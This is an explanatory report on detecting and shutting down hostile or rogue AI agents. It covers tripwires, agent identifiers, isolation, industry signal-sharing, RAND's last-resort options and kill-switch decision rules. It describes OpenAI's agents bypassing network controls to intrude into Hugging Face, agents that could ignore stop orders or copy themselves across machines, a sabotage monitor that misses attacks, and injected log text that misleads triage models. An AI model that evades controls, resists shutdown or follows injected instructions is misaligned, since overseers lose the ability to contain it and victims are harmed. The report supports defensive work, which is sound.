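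The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends honeytokens and similar tripwires in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, its advice of 24 November 2026 on attack frameworks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these are meant to give early warning, waste the agent's time and attempts, and keep it away from real assets. The warning is probably the most valuable of these benefits. A full attempt at AISI's test network can cost less than $100, so wasted attempts drain an attacker's budget slowly.

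The NCSC also advises organisations to remove anything from error messages that an agent could use to plan its next move. It says these frameworks mostly exploit weak interfaces, default or leaked passwords, and configuration mistakes. Fixing those would stop many attacks before a decoy was needed.

### Identifiers for cooperative agents

As companies deploy more agents of their own, a defender who sees automated activity needs to know whose it is. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry persistent identifiers that the other side can verify cryptographically. In the simplest version, the agent's operator signs each request with a secret key. The receiving system checks the signature against a published key and records which agent made the request.

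This can establish that a request came from the holder of a particular key, but not that the request is harmless. A hostile agent can leave out the identifier, and its traffic then looks the same as traffic from people and older programs that have never had one. An infrastructure operator could refuse unidentified agents, but would first have to work out which unidentified visitors were agents. An attacker who steals a key, or takes over an agent that has one, also gets a valid identity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore also call for better runtime attestation, meaning evidence of what software is using the identity at that moment.

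Identifiers are more useful when an agent does something its well-meaning operator didn't intend. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to make it as easy as possible for outsiders to trace an agent's activity back to them. Hugging Face and OpenAI did not connect the July intrusion to OpenAI's agents until nine days after it began. A signature on the agents' requests could have let them make that connection with a single query. But the agents had bypassed OpenAI's network controls, so the intrusion traffic would have lacked any signature added at the approved exit.

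### AI triage and the limits of automatic response

Better sensors produce more alerts, and security teams already receive more than they can investigate. They cope by spending most of their time on attacks that look sophisticated and handling the rest quickly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that this will stop working if agents make sophisticated attacks common. They recommend AI systems that filter and rank alerts and explain how they might be connected.

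Hugging Face had such a system but probably still took two days or more to detect the July intrusion over a weekend. Triage helps identify an attack faster, but someone with the authority to act has to receive the result.

Triage models also read text that an attacker may have written, such as a command or file name in a log. That text can contain instructions meant for the model, which could cause it to rank a serious intrusion as routine. Defenders can keep simple rules that alert a person to the most dangerous events, however the model ranks them.

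The next step would be to let the software isolate machines automatically. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, as saying the obstacles are usually organisational. A hospital's security team cannot risk breaking its own systems the way an attacker can. He advises organisations to start by automating the lowest-risk actions, which often means having the software advise a human instead of changing anything directly.

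Chismon also wants research that could prove an action is safe. For example, he suggests using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. Software could then close an unused route without risking disconnecting a customer.

### Isolating machines and cutting connections

Isolating a machine through EDR usually takes one command. The software blocks every network connection except its own link to the security team, so investigators can still examine the machine and its memory. If an intruder with administrator access has disabled the software, the team can block the machine at the network switch instead.

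Isolation works best when defenders know how far the attack has spread. At Hugging Face, agents reached 41 production machines. Isolating only one would have left the other 40 connected and might have alerted the agents that they had been detected. Teams often prefer to find all the affected machines and isolate them at the same time, but an agent can do a lot of damage during the search.

Stolen credentials can let an intruder back in through a clean machine. Changing the password often doesn't keep the intruder out, because many services issue a token at login and accept it until it expires. The service has to cancel the token separately, along with any longer-lived token that can obtain new ones. The Russian-linked group GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen tokens, so a defender who cancelled only the current ones would have gained very little time.

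Companies can also block traffic from their networks to model services, which would have stopped LAMEHUG from getting its commands. This might not disrupt anyone in an accounts department, but developers may use the same services all day, so a company would do better to allow only approved programs to connect. Blocking fails if the attacker uses a reseller or private server that isn't on the blocklist. It also fails when the agent program runs outside the victim's network, as in many attacks, because its traffic to the model never crosses that network.

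Defenders can also cut command and control, the communication by which an attacker directs software on compromised machines. They can change the address returned for the attacker's domain name so that the malware contacts a server run by the defenders, who can then identify infected machines by their connections to it. A network operator can instead discard all traffic to the attacker's address, which is simpler but identifies fewer victims and blocks anything else at that address.

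Redirection is hard when instructions pass through popular public services, as some did in the Hugging Face intrusion, because blocking the service would also cut off ordinary users. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI malware to need less outside direction, or none, as more of its decision-making happens inside the victim's network. If the model also runs there, the attack can continue after every external connection is cut, so defenders have to isolate the affected machines.

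### The NCSC's advice on separating an agent from its model

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI systems. The NCSC wants these organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, they do this by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

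An organisation needs to cut both the agent's connection to its model and its network access. A command that is already running can keep copying files without the model, and a program that loses network access but can still reach its model may try another way out. The advice therefore also includes running agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach locally and over the network, and giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials.

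The NCSC tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose its controls. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains the three levels: the agent suggests actions for a person to take, the agent acts with a person approving each step, or the agent acts alone. Agents with more autonomy need stronger controls, and organisations should not rely on the safety features built into the model.

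This advice suits an operator that has lost control of its agent. In July, OpenAI would have benefited from a tested way to cut these connections. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said of the year's incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough. The victim of somebody else's agent can use the same method only if part of the agent runs on the victim's machines.

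### Cleaning machines that belong to other people

Owners often don't know that an attacker has hijacked their computers, and the law generally forbids private defenders from breaking into those computers to clean them. Police can sometimes do so with a court's permission. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a judge issue a single warrant for remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Before then, investigators generally had to apply for a warrant in each district where a computer was located.

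In April 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to clean hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers. Intruders had installed web shells, small programs that accept commands through a web page. The FBI sent commands through the shells to copy them as evidence and then delete them. It did not repair the flaw that had let the intruders in or search for other malware they might have left.

A larger operation in August 2023 targeted Qakbot, malware that the FBI had found on more than 700,000 computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. The FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to servers it controlled and used them to make infected machines download a program that removed the malware. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, spying malware linked to China, from about 4,258 American computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had worked out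 how to make PlugX delete itself.

Operation Endgame, a series of police actions that Europol has coordinated since May 2024, targets the infrastructure behind such malware. The first round took down or disrupted more than 100 servers and took control of over 2,000 domains. A round in May 2025 took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and led to international arrest warrants for 20 people. In November 2025, police took down 1,025 more servers. The malware families affected included several that criminals use to get into a network before installing ransomware.

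These operations more often delay criminals than stop them for good. Researchers saw Qakbot in new attacks by December 2023, less than four months after the FBI's operation. DanaBot, one of the targets in May 2025, returned in a new version that November.

Seizing servers and domains would still work against adaptive agents, because an agent has to store its tools and communicate somewhere. Police could still redirect traffic to identify victims. Remote removal would be harder. The operations against Qakbot and PlugX relied on a single command that had the same effect on every infected machine, and agents that rewrite their own programs may not share such a command. Investigators might send an agent written instructions to stop, but it could ignore them. An agent could also rebuild its infrastructure faster than a criminal group could, and police would have nobody to arrest if no human were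 directing it.

### RAND's last-resort options

If an AI system had copied itself onto machines around the world whose owners could not or would not help, isolating endpoints one at a time might be hopeless. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme responses to such an emergency. He assumes the system threatens imminent catastrophe, and considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might take quickly by itself. He leaves out local measures such as segmenting networks or cutting power to data centres.

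One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to produce an electromagnetic pulse. The fast first part of the pulse can create electric fields of up to 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre conductor and destroy small electronic components. Longer cables pick up more energy. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold. Vermeer thinks the construction of large computing facilities may shield them especially well, though nobody can determine the pulse's real effect without trying it.

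The number of weapons would also be enormous. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a field above 75% of the maximum over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Covering the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100 detonations. They would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war. The pulse might do more damage to power grids than to well-shielded computers, leaving people less able to fight whatever survived. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to known targets would do less harm.

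A second option is to shut down much of the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do this. The first uses the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once. Automatic systems might also reverse the changes.

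Shutting down the domain name system would be easier. This system translates names into numerical addresses, and at its top are 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. The root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers keep their own records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. People would then have great difficulty finding websites, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses, so the most practical form of shutdown might hinder people more than the AI.

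Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. The shutdown would also interfere with finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems.

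None of these shutdowns would remove the AI from machines it had already reached. Responders would have to organise the clean-up without the internet, and security teams would lose contact with many of the machines they isolate and repair through online EDR services.

Vermeer's third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the system and delete it. Both would have to break into other people's computers at least as well as the rogue system does. The hunter/killer would also have to remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that the necessary restrictions could make it too weak to win. It might compensate with far more computing power, since its operators could give it whole data centres.

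Even a simple version can go wrong, as the Welchia worm did in 2003. It spread between computers, removing another worm called Blaster and installing Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both worms exploited. This generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps' shared intranet. Welchia followed a fixed program, while a hunter/killer AI would have to make its own decisions on machines its operators had never seen.

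Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He expects more from arrangements made before a crisis that would let governments and companies respond together quickly at local, regional and national level. Those responses could include the local measures his paper sets aside, such as cutting power to one cluster of data centres while leaving everyone else connected.

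## Joining signals held by different companies

Governments and companies can respond to an attack together only if they know they are looking at the same one. OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to work this out in July 2026, although both wanted an answer. This is harder when attackers split their work between companies, as those who attacked the Mexican government did.

### One attack in three sets of records

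Suppose an attacker has stolen the password of an employee of a hospital supplier. At 02:10 the attacker rents an ordinary server from a cloud company. At 02:30 an agent program on that server starts asking a commercial model how a remote-access product stores its settings. At 03:05 the agent uses the stolen password to log in to the supplier's network.

The cloud company, the model company and the supplier each lack a good reason to close an account or alert on-call staff. The cloud company sees a new customer. The model company's classifier gives the prompts a medium score, as it often does for prompts from IT administrators. The supplier's log shows a login with the correct password from an unfamiliar IP address, which also happens when an employee travels.

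The network address connects these records. The supplier's log contains the address the login came from, so the cloud company can look up which customer held that address at 03:05, and the model company can look up which account was sending requests from it. They need the time because cloud companies reassign addresses. The time alone is a weak clue, because if the cloud company starts 7,200 servers a day, about 300 of them started in the hour before the login. Together, the records show that the user of a server less than an hour old asked about a remote-access product and then logged in to a company's network, which would justify a call to the supplier.

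The address doesn't always match, for instance when traffic passes through a proxy. Investigators then need other fields, each of which can expose information about innocent customers.

| Shared field | What it can connect | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Events that happen close together | When a person works |
| Network address | The login, the server and the model account | Rough location, and sometimes a household or employer |
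| Account token: an email address or card number that both companies scramble in the same way | The cloud account and the model account | That one person uses both services; the email address too, if somebody guesses it and scrambles the guess |
| Request identifier: the model company's label for each request | An agent's log found on a server and the model company's records | Little by itself, but it leads the model company to the conversation |
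| Tool pattern: the order and timing of commands | Commands the model requested and commands the victim recorded | What a customer is working on, including the weaknesses of a security tester's clients |

Tool patterns might link an attacker's separate accounts and addresses, but they are the least developed of these clues. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe tracing scattered outputs to a common source as an open research problem. They also suggest studying the writing style of attackers' prompts, but warn that such techniques carry serious privacy risks.

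### The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an industry-run Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE) to make such comparisons routine. Its only job would be to detect and disrupt hostile AI agents. Its members would be cloud companies and model providers from many countries, including smaller providers whose models lag behind the best. Hospitals, banks and other likely victims would mostly deal with it through their national response teams and their industries' information-sharing bodies.

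The exchange would collect signals from its members, look for patterns across those signals and alert the affected organisations. It would also coordinate action, for example by having a model company and a cloud company close an attacker's accounts at the same time. The proposal leaves the legal and technical requirements for joint action to later research.

Only 55 minutes pass between the rental and the login in the example, so reports written by hand would arrive too late. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore use CRISP as a model, a programme in which electricity companies install a device that automatically sends network data to a central team. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. An AI equivalent would put sensors where customers' requests enter a provider's systems. Members could instead run decoys and pool the results, which would involve much less customer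 data.

The comparison with CRISP is imperfect because an electricity company shares data about its own network to protect itself and its industry, whereas a model company would share data about its customers largely to protect other people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want a government sponsor to ensure that the sharing serves the public. They see the United States as the most natural candidate, but its cybersecurity funding is uncertain, so they also suggest a smaller country or a group of countries. Membership fees would provide steadier funding but could keep warnings from organisations that can't pay.

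### How far the fraud precedent goes

The ACE is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to pool evidence of scams and fraud. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the exchange has grown from 40 million signals to over 700 million, and that about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations receiving them. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have all supported it, so large competitors will evidently build a shared institution to deal with fraud.

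Fraud signals are easier to share, however. The web address of a fake bank is usually public, contains little private information and is harmful by itself, so any company that receives it can block it. The prompts in the example are private and only look suspicious beside the other two records. The 60% figure also measures how many signals were new, not how many were correct or how much fraud they prevented. The precedent is therefore evidence that companies would join an exchange, but much weaker evidence that the exchange could find an agent.

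### A standard for public alerts

Small organisations often lack the staff to take part in a sharing body, and many such bodies cover only one country or a few allies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore also propose a standard for public alerts about agent attacks. Model providers and other companies that agents depend on would issue these alerts.

Current reports are hard to compare. They often name a product, such as Claude Code, without the model version, and give figures for automation without defining them, as Anthropic did for GTG-1002. Under the standard, an alert would list the affected platforms, likely impact, severity and countermeasures, as ordinary security bulletins do. It would add:

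- the exact model version;
- the software that coordinated the agents;
- how the attackers got past the model's safeguards;
- how much of the work the agents did, using an agreed definition.

The attackers' techniques and tools would take priority over file hashes and addresses, which agents can easily change. Hashes are also less useful than they were, since the security company CrowdStrike classed 79% of attacks detected in 2025 as malware-free. Each alert would have a version for people and one for machines, so that a defender's software could start searching its logs without waiting for someone to read the text.

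The proposal calls for timely alerts but sets no deadline in hours. By comparison, a planned US rule would require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the campaign. A 72-hour deadline could help the attacker's next target, though it would be too late for the victim of a three-hour intrusion.

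Attackers can also read public alerts, and an agent might change its methods soon after one appears. An alert that explains how somebody bypassed a safeguard could also teach others to do it. Focusing alerts on steps that an attack requires would reduce the first problem. Providers could reduce both by first warning the companies that can cut the attacker off, then publishing once those companies have acted. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that AI companies already share early findings with unnamed partners, leaving other defenders uninformed. A standard that allowed early warnings would need to specify who receives them and how long before publication.

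### What existing bodies have done

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is probably the closest thing model companies have to an information exchange. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to it as model developers, but its rules exclude companies that only rent out GPUs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that the rules exclude cloud companies. All the members are American, and the forum divides its work between cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI policy.

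Each Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) serves one industry. The financial one has members in more than seventy countries, and a group of its largest institutions has worked with US Cyber Command to disrupt attacks. Much of an ISAC's work is more routine, such as WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), which told water utilities about a new federal programme two days after its launch. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that funding cuts have affected some ISACs and that some now charge fees. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service remains free, but CSIS cites a congressional research report that found that the value of such programmes varies.

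Cloud companies have no equivalent arrangement for flaws in their own services. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* finds that each runs its own voluntary reporting programme and that nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud exists in another. An industry group has designed a common format for cloud security notifications but cannot require providers to use it.

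The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. In 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues still described it as a proposal. They think it could form the basis for an ACE, but expect companies to be wary of giving chat logs to a government body. A national centre would also see less of an attack that crosses borders.

Gold Eagle has got further, but it deals with software flaws, not attacks in progress. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 under an executive order signed on 2 June. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws reported, and many reports are duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. It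 sends those that qualify to VINCE, a platform where people who find flaws coordinate disclosure with the companies responsible for the software. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built and operates VINCE.

Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted soon after the launch that the government had not explained how it would protect the information companies submit. The White House promised patching at unprecedented speed and scale. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the White House's promises overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle would not have helped the hospital supplier, because the attacker used a stolen password and the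 programme does not collect information such as the prompts, the rental or the login.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Gold Eagle and the ISACs rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a US law that lets companies voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and exempts that sharing from antitrust law, which might otherwise deter competitors from exchanging information. It also keeps shared information out of public records requests and limits how regulators can use it. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted American telecommunications networks.

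The Act only partly fits the matching example. It covers information needed to describe or identify a threat, and companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to one. Until someone makes the match, nobody knows whether the rental or the prompts are related to a threat. A company's lawyers could reasonably doubt that the Act lets it send records of thousands of ordinary rentals to an exchange in case one is relevant.

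Congress has also made the Act hard to rely on:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires as a government shutdown begins |
| Late 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second short lapse, a new law extends it to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress passes a stopgap that extends it to 11 December 2026 |

As of 23 November 2026, the US cyber information-sharing law was still due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address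 free speech concerns (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

Industry groups told Congress that a lapse would put Gold Eagle fundamentally at risk. The first lapse offers little support for such a strong claim, since Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. But it was short, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act. They might be more cautious if the Act expired for good, and would have little reason to build expensive new sharing systems while Congress renews it only a few months at a time.

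### Objections to pooling the signals

Legal protection makes sharing less risky but doesn't give a company a reason to do it. A model company that reports an attack admits that criminals use its product, and it may reveal how its monitoring works to competitors. In return, it could learn about attackers it had missed among its own customers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that industry has sometimes resisted such schemes and might ignore an alert standard.

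An exchange could also send its members more weak signals than they can check. If ten companies each shared 1,000 signals a day with all the others, each would receive 9,000 a day and, at five minutes per signal, spend 750 hours of work checking them. The exchange would have to do the matching itself and pass on only the cases where records from different companies fit together. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want research into the smallest amount of data that would allow this.

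Collecting less data would also help with privacy, and so would comparing it in encrypted form. Private set intersection lets two companies learn which addresses appear on both their lists without revealing the others. This works well for addresses and account tokens, which either match exactly or don't. Tool patterns are harder to match this way, because two records of the same attack will rarely be identical.

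Any data the exchange stores will attract attackers. They could steal customers' conversations and learn which behaviour the members look for. A hostile company might join to read the alerts, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest an inner tier of trusted members. Alternatively, the companies could keep their own records and the exchange could send them queries. The hospital supplier would submit the address and time of the strange login, and the cloud and model companies would search their own logs. The exchange would then hold little worth stealing, but it would find only the attacks that someone had thought to ask about.

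## Deciding when to cut off: false alarms, delay and harm to bystanders

Even after companies compare their records, they usually have a suspicion rather than proof. A company must then decide whether to cut off a customer who may be innocent. That decision depends on how often the alarms are right, how much harm a cut-off would prevent, and how long the company can safely spend investigating.

### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

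Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which are attacking somebody. Its prompt classifier catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are attackers.

Now suppose the provider also checks the network activity of every flagged account. This check catches 90% of the attackers among them and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent customers, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. That leaves 81 attackers and about 100 innocent customers, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct, but the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 attackers.

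Real checks are rarely this independent, because a customer who looks suspicious on one check often looks suspicious on another. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 innocent customers are security testers, and the network check wrongly flags 30% of them. It would flag 600 testers and 80 other innocent customers, and only 11% of its flags would be right.

A monitor can keep missing the same attacks when it is run repeatedly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran a monitor for sabotage by its own models ten times on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only some of the time and 20 never, so its average catch rate was at least 23%. If the ten trials had been independent at that rate, about 3 attacks would have escaped all of them, instead of 20. Running a similar monitor again would therefore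 add little. Phoning the supposed client of a security test would add more, because it brings in new evidence.

### When a cut-off is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an account is attacking, *H* the harm that cutting it off would avert, and *C* the cost of cutting off an innocent customer. Leaving the account open has an expected cost of *pH*. Cutting it off has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The provider should therefore cut off the account when

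*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

*H* includes only harm that the action can still prevent, so data that the attacker has already stolen doesn't count. A milder action usually has a smaller *H* as well as a smaller *C*. The amounts below are invented.

| Action | *C* | *H* | Required probability | After the classifier alone (0.9%) | After both independent checks (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
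| Slow the account for ten minutes | $5 | $2,000 | 0.25% | Act | Act |
| Suspend the account for an hour | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% | Wait, narrowly | Act |
| Close the account permanently | $200,000 | $120,000 | 63% | Wait | Wait |

The provider can slow the account automatically even though more than 99% of the affected customers are innocent. Slowing accounts would cost the 10,000 innocent customers $50,000 in total but avert $180,000 of harm from the 90 attackers. It also gives the provider time to run the network check.

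Halting a whole model requires a stricter rule than suspending one account. Suspending a real attacker's account harms no innocent customer, but halting a model cuts off bystanders whether or not the attack is real. If their total loss is *D*, the halt is worthwhile only when *pH* > *D*, or *p* > *D*/*H*. If a halt would cost other customers $200 million and avert $250 million of harm, the provider would need to be more than 80% sure that the attack is real. The rule for a single account would have set the threshold at 44%, which the two checks would have just met.

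An estimate of the harm a halt would avert should also exclude any harm that a narrower action could prevent. If suspending one account would stop nearly all the damage, halting the model for everyone adds little benefit.

These formulas are unreliable when the estimates put into them are poor. If someone claims that a halt would avert a trillion dollars of harm, the required probability in the last example falls to 0.02%, and almost any alarm would justify a halt. A very large *H* therefore needs evidence too, such as proof that an agent has reached the controls of a power station, rather than a general fear that it might.

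### How long the response takes

The harm a company can still avert shrinks while it investigates. The total delay is

detection + attribution + decision + execution.

Detection lasts from the start of the attack until a useful alarm. Attribution lasts until the company knows which account, machine or process to stop. Decision lasts until someone authorises the cut-off, and execution lasts until the activity has stopped.

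In the Hugging Face case, the delays came from detection and from carrying out the shutdown. More than eight days passed between the first confirmed leak and the alert that led OpenAI to act, and the full shutdown took another ten. OpenAI began stopping its test runs before it had linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident.

To cut off an attack, a company only needs to identify what to stop. Working out who was behind the attack and whether it depended on new AI capabilities can wait. The US government has no systematic way to determine the latter, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

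Security companies have made it faster to shut down AI agents inside a customer's own network. CrowdStrike sells a tool that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says the harder part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did.

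OpenAI now gives its responders 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. The table compares this with the speed of attacks in 2025 and 2026.

| Attack or stage of an attack | Duration | Share taken up by a 30-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025): finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 13–50% |
| GTG-1002 (2025): extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 8–25% |
| ShinyHunters affiliate: from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours | 17% |
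| Hugging Face (2026): from the first command on a production machine to administrative access across several clusters | Under 13 hours | At least 4% |
| Mexican government agencies (2025–26): whole campaign | One to two and a half months | Less than 0.1% |

Thirty minutes is short enough for all of these attacks if the rest of the response is quick. If a company took two hours to detect the three-hour attack and 45 minutes to find the account, it would have only 15 minutes left to decide and act. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from alert to first action, which would have been too late.

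### Which decisions can wait for a person

OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from its developer's intentions. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that security engineers and researchers still make that decision. Their rule of pausing when in doubt is a sensible default for OpenAI's own experiments, which it can usually restart with little loss, but it would be a poor default for a hospital's account.

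People also make mistakes when they review too many alarms. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval unreliable because people are inconsistent, especially at repetitive tasks. In the invented example, reviewing each of the classifier's flags for ten minutes would take about 1,680 hours and find one attacker in every 112 cases. Reviewing only the accounts that both checks flagged would take 30 hours, and nearly half of those accounts would belong to attackers.

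A provider can let software immediately slow an account, hold a risky tool request or save the relevant logs. A person should decide whether to impose a longer suspension on an account that supports a critical service, and that person has to be on call to decide within minutes. The provider can wait for a fuller investigation before permanently closing an account, publicly attributing the attack or carrying out a planned withdrawal of a model, provided a temporary measure is already containing the attack.

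A model-wide halt is the hardest case because it needs strong evidence but may also be urgent. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists disagreement over whether a system is out of control as one reason narrower responses might fail. Companies can shorten that debate by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a halt, such as confirmed attacks from several accounts that continue after the accounts are suspended. Waiting for complete agreement during an emergency could use up all the time saved by fast detection.

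### Harm from the shutdown itself

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned on 12 November 2026 that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdown with the safety systems that halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. It distinguishes disconnecting one chip from disconnecting a data centre, and blocking one internet address from cutting many connections.

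Their advice is to match the action to the incident. A criminal using a commercial model might need only a blocked address or restricted access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing might require several broader measures, and the organisations that control them would have to coordinate. Before issuing an order, officials would need to know:

- where the incident is coming from;
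- which action, or combination of actions, would stop it with the least disruption;
- who controls that action and how to reach them;
- how to verify that it worked.

Deciding when to cut off is harder for an AI provider than for a refinery. A refinery's safety system measures something like pressure and closes a particular valve, whereas an AI provider often has to infer an attack from ambiguous text, and its cutoff may affect thousands of unrelated customers. Providers need to have precise controls in place before an emergency. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic suspended two models for everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't separate out the foreign users covered by a US order.

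Halting a model for every user may hurt small companies most. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that large companies can afford to use a wider range of models, while smaller ones are more likely to rely on the same few. He recommends that each organisation list its important processes, the models they use, and the data and systems connected to those models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio adds that organisations should look for alternative models where they can. An alternative helps little if staff have never tested it on the actual work, or if it runs through the same provider and goes down in the same halt.

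Cutting off a model that a critical service relies on can harm people beyond the provider and its customer. Power grids and financial systems are closely interconnected (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build*, 2026), so a failure in one organisation can affect others. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent referrals and the model stops without warning, the hospital needs enough staff to sort them by hand and a way to find the cases the model had not finished. The provider may earn only a few dollars from those requests, so it can't use the account's revenue to estimate *C*.

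A halt can also help the attacker by cutting off the model defenders use to read logs and find stolen credentials, much as Hugging Face was hindered when the commercial models refused its requests. If the attacker is using a different model, the attack continues while the investigation slows.

Stopping the activity too early can also deprive investigators of evidence. An agent's next few requests might reveal another victim or a backdoor it has just installed. The chance of finding such evidence rarely justifies letting an attack on real people continue, but the provider can often block the agent's actions while preserving the record of what it did. The provider should save that record automatically at cut-off, because someone rushing to suspend an account may forget.

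### Garman's case for ordinary controls

In the November essay that likened a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, Amazon's Matt Garman argued that hype was making people worse at managing risk. According to TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026), he also compared AI models to water that finds a crack in a house's foundation. A model pursues its given objective and will go through any gap in its boundaries, whether or not anyone would call it malicious.

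Garman wants companies to control what a system can do, whatever is running inside it. Hindustan Times reports that he called on developers to monitor their models continuously and stress-test the controls, because models sometimes behave unexpectedly. He said building responsible software might even include halting production of new models.

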